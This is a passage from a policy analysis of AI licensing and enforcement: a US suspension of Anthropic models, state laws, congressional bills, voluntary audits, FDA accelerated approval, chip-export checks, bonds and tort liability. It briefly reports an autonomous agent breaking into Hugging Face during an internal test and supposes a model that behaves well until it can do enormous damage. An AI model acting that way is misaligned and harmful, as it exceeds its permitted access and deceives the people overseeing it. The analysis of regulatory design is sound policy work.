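The licence was very effective at getting Anthropic's attention. The models went offline within hours, the company's engineers met officials almost daily, and the government restored access in stages. Such speed would be valuable in a real emergency. The sanction was also large. Being offline for 18 days would have cost Anthropic about $150 million for each 10% of its revenue that came from the two models.

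The commitments that ended the episode are much weaker as conditions. None of the three, as Reuters described them, includes a number or a deadline. Officials could accuse almost any developer of failing to address security risks "proactively", because users keep finding new jailbreaks. The government would discover a failure to report malicious activity only if it learned of that activity from somebody else. A better condition would specify the kinds of attack the safeguard must resist, the test that measures this, and how many days Anthropic has to fix a failure.

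The Commerce Department decided there was a problem, negotiated the remedy and kept the power to decide whether Anthropic had complied. Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Other developers therefore could not learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law, using a power the department had apparently never used. Experts told Reuters that customers normally use AI models over the internet, and that export rules do not cover remote access.

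If the government did approve Fable 5 before its release, the order also gave developers less reason to cooperate with official testing, since Anthropic had cooperated and still lost access to its market. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the June order was retaliation, but the suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if someone independent had made the decision and published the reasons.

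### Laws with fixed penalties

No American law yet requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 11 minutes in mid-2026.

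New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All these state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Harm that builds up through many small incidents would not count.

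The European Union's AI Act has stronger sanctions. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most capable ones to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $46 billion in revenue, the limit would be about $1.4 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which gives it much of a licensing authority's power even though providers don't need its approval in advance. The Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, and companies have little experience of how it will use them.

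### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares four bills. Three would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

| Bill | Who checks | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
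| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company reports incidents and the department verifies that it has obeyed orders | The department can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

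The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, is the only one of the four proposals that would create a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

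The revised FRONTIER Act exists only as a summary, but the July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), shows how its audits might work. Each year a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. But the developer would still choose the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

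A developer could also weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. Breaching these duties would cost up to $1 million a day. PolicyRisk reports that the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for violating an emergency order.

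The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed procedure. It covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Operators would have to be able to stop such a system and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, and would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar check.

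A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Making the company obey first is sensible when a model is causing harm. The five-day rule is the weak part, because it lets the department reject a request without giving reasons.

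The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for those involving emergency orders. Even the higher fine is too small to deter the largest developers. The developer in the earlier calculation would lose $83 million a day by shutting down, so it would save $63 million a day by paying the fine and carrying on. At the same profit margin, the fine exceeds the cost of obeying only if the system's revenue is less than about $11 billion a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, and a company that defied a court would risk much more than the fine.

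The next table compares the penalties for a single breach that saves the large developer $116 million. It assumes that an audit is certain and that the running example's error rates apply, so the developer must have about $212 million at stake.

| Sanction | Most the developer could lose | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| California's fine | $1 million | No |
| New York's fine, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | No |
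| July FRONTIER Act's fine | $1 million a day | After 212 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary fine | $2 million a day | After 106 days |
| EU AI Act's fine | About $1.4 billion | Yes |
| Suspension of all services | About $83 million a day | After two and a half days |

A law's coverage matters as much as the size of its fines. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the agent was taking part in an internal test and used an unreleased model.

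Developers have also made proposals. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), a leaked draft bill circulated by Anthropic would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. A fixed wait before a public release is easy to verify, but an auditor would need detailed internal records to know when a company's researchers had begun using a model.

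Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license AI companies rather than their models. Companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and their executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Personal liability may deter executives whose companies could easily absorb a fine, but ten years is a very long time between renewals in this industry.

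### Auditors hired by the end of December

While Congress considers these bills, the White House relies on an accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On 3 December his AI task force agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to adopt minimum standards for its internal controls. By then the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

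Anybody can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline. It is more important, but harder, to find out how much the auditor can see and what happens if it finds a problem. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor with the right skills and no other business with the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

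The accord may still be useful, because once the auditors have started work, Congress can see what access they received and which problems they reported, and could write those details into a law.

### Drugs approved before proof

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, or the company does not run it properly, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

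Many companies were slow to produce the proof. A company that expects bad results has a reason to delay them, because it can keep earning money from the drug in the meantime. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and for 35 of those at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs covered by 18 of those 35 approvals.

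The FDA has also been lenient with the results. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29. Another 10 had left the market for the use originally approved, and 7 were awaiting a decision.

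Withdrawing an approval can take years if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed approved until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Congress also required companies to report their progress every six months and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The trial requirement helps because refusing approval is much easier than withdrawing a drug that patients already depend on. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab for two uses because the confirmatory trials had not made enough progress in enrolling patients.

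An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to appoint evaluators and start monitoring before it received a licence, and could make the licence expire unless the developer submitted satisfactory results. As with a holdback, delay would then hurt the developer. The licence period would have to be short, because the model would probably be out of use before a four-year confirmatory study finished. Accelerated approval is also a poor precedent for a model that could cause a disaster in its first week, because it suits harms that emerge patient by patient, which leaves time to stop.

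### When weak rules make products less safe

A licence can also make an AI product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share the revenue, and both can invest in safety. In this model, a weak minimum standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe.

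A simplified example shows why. Suppose each unit of safety earns the developer $6 million and the specialist $4 million, and producing n units costs either of them n² million dollars. Without a rule, the developer produces 3 units and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 5. Now suppose the specialist may sell the product only if it reaches 4 units. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will produce all 4 units itself. They cost the specialist $16 million and earn it $16 million, so it breaks even. The developer's profit rises from $21 million to $24 million, and safety falls from 5 units to 4.

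In this example, any minimum between 3.5 and 5 units reduces safety, and a lower minimum has no effect. Requiring the developer to produce at least 3 units itself would solve the problem. In the full model, suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

The result depends on the developer knowing that the specialist will do the safety work the developer skips. A hospital that cannot retrain an unsafe model may stop using it, which would give the developer a reason to improve it. Even so, regulators that license only the final uses of AI should check whether developers respond by doing less safety work.

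### Chips and unverified end users

When a government licenses the export of AI chips, it cannot check after delivery whether the buyer is meeting the licence conditions. The seller and buyer state who will use the chips and where, but the buyer can later move, resell or rent them out. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

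Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Earlier in the year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that statement at a Senate hearing on 3 December and later accused Huang of lying to Congress. Huang said he had not known of any diversion, Hashim and colleagues report.

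Whether or not the allegations are true, a seller's count is weak evidence of compliance. Nvidia profits from the sales, and a count on one day doesn't show who was using the chips or where they went later. An independent inspector could get better evidence by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. A random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip if the buyer has diverted 5% of its chips, and a 63% chance if it has diverted 1%.

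Hardware could make some of these checks automatic. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a random message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Slow networks and relays can only make the chip appear further away than it is. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

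Regulators can know where a chip is without knowing who is renting it or what they are doing with it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would report their training runs, and inspectors would check the records of a random sample of chips against those reports. Other researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless the government renews a digital licence. The government could then revoke a licence after the chip was exported, but thieves could try to disable the licensing mechanism, and buyers might fear that a foreign government would use it against them.

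### Bonds and insurance for catastrophic harm

A government could also require a developer to post a bond, a sum it forfeits if it breaks the licence, or to insure against the harm its model might cause. In the United States, each large nuclear reactor carries $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all the reactors share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate.

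Bonds are better suited to deterring breaches than to compensating for a true catastrophe, which nobody could pay for afterwards. A $1 billion bond would cover a thousandth of a $1 trillion disaster, and the insurer might fail too. But the government can take the bond when it finds a breach, before any harm occurs. A bond of that size would deter the large developer from skipping its test at an audit rate of about 21%. At the 2% fee assumed earlier, it would cost $20 million a year. Taking the bond would also punish the company without cutting off its customers.

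*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes another way to make developers pay for risking harm that no court could compensate. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer took such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. Suppose a practice has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident and a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected catastrophic loss is $10 million, but the minor accident happens only 1% of the time, so the court would add $1 billion to the damages for that accident. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, since many developers could not pay such an award.

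The method requires courts to estimate tiny probabilities, and it gives developers a strong reason to hide minor accidents. It also works only if the practices that could cause a catastrophe tend to cause smaller accidents first. If a model is likely to behave well until it can do enormous damage, courts will have no earlier accident to act on. The government would then have to stop the model before release, using tests that can detect the danger.
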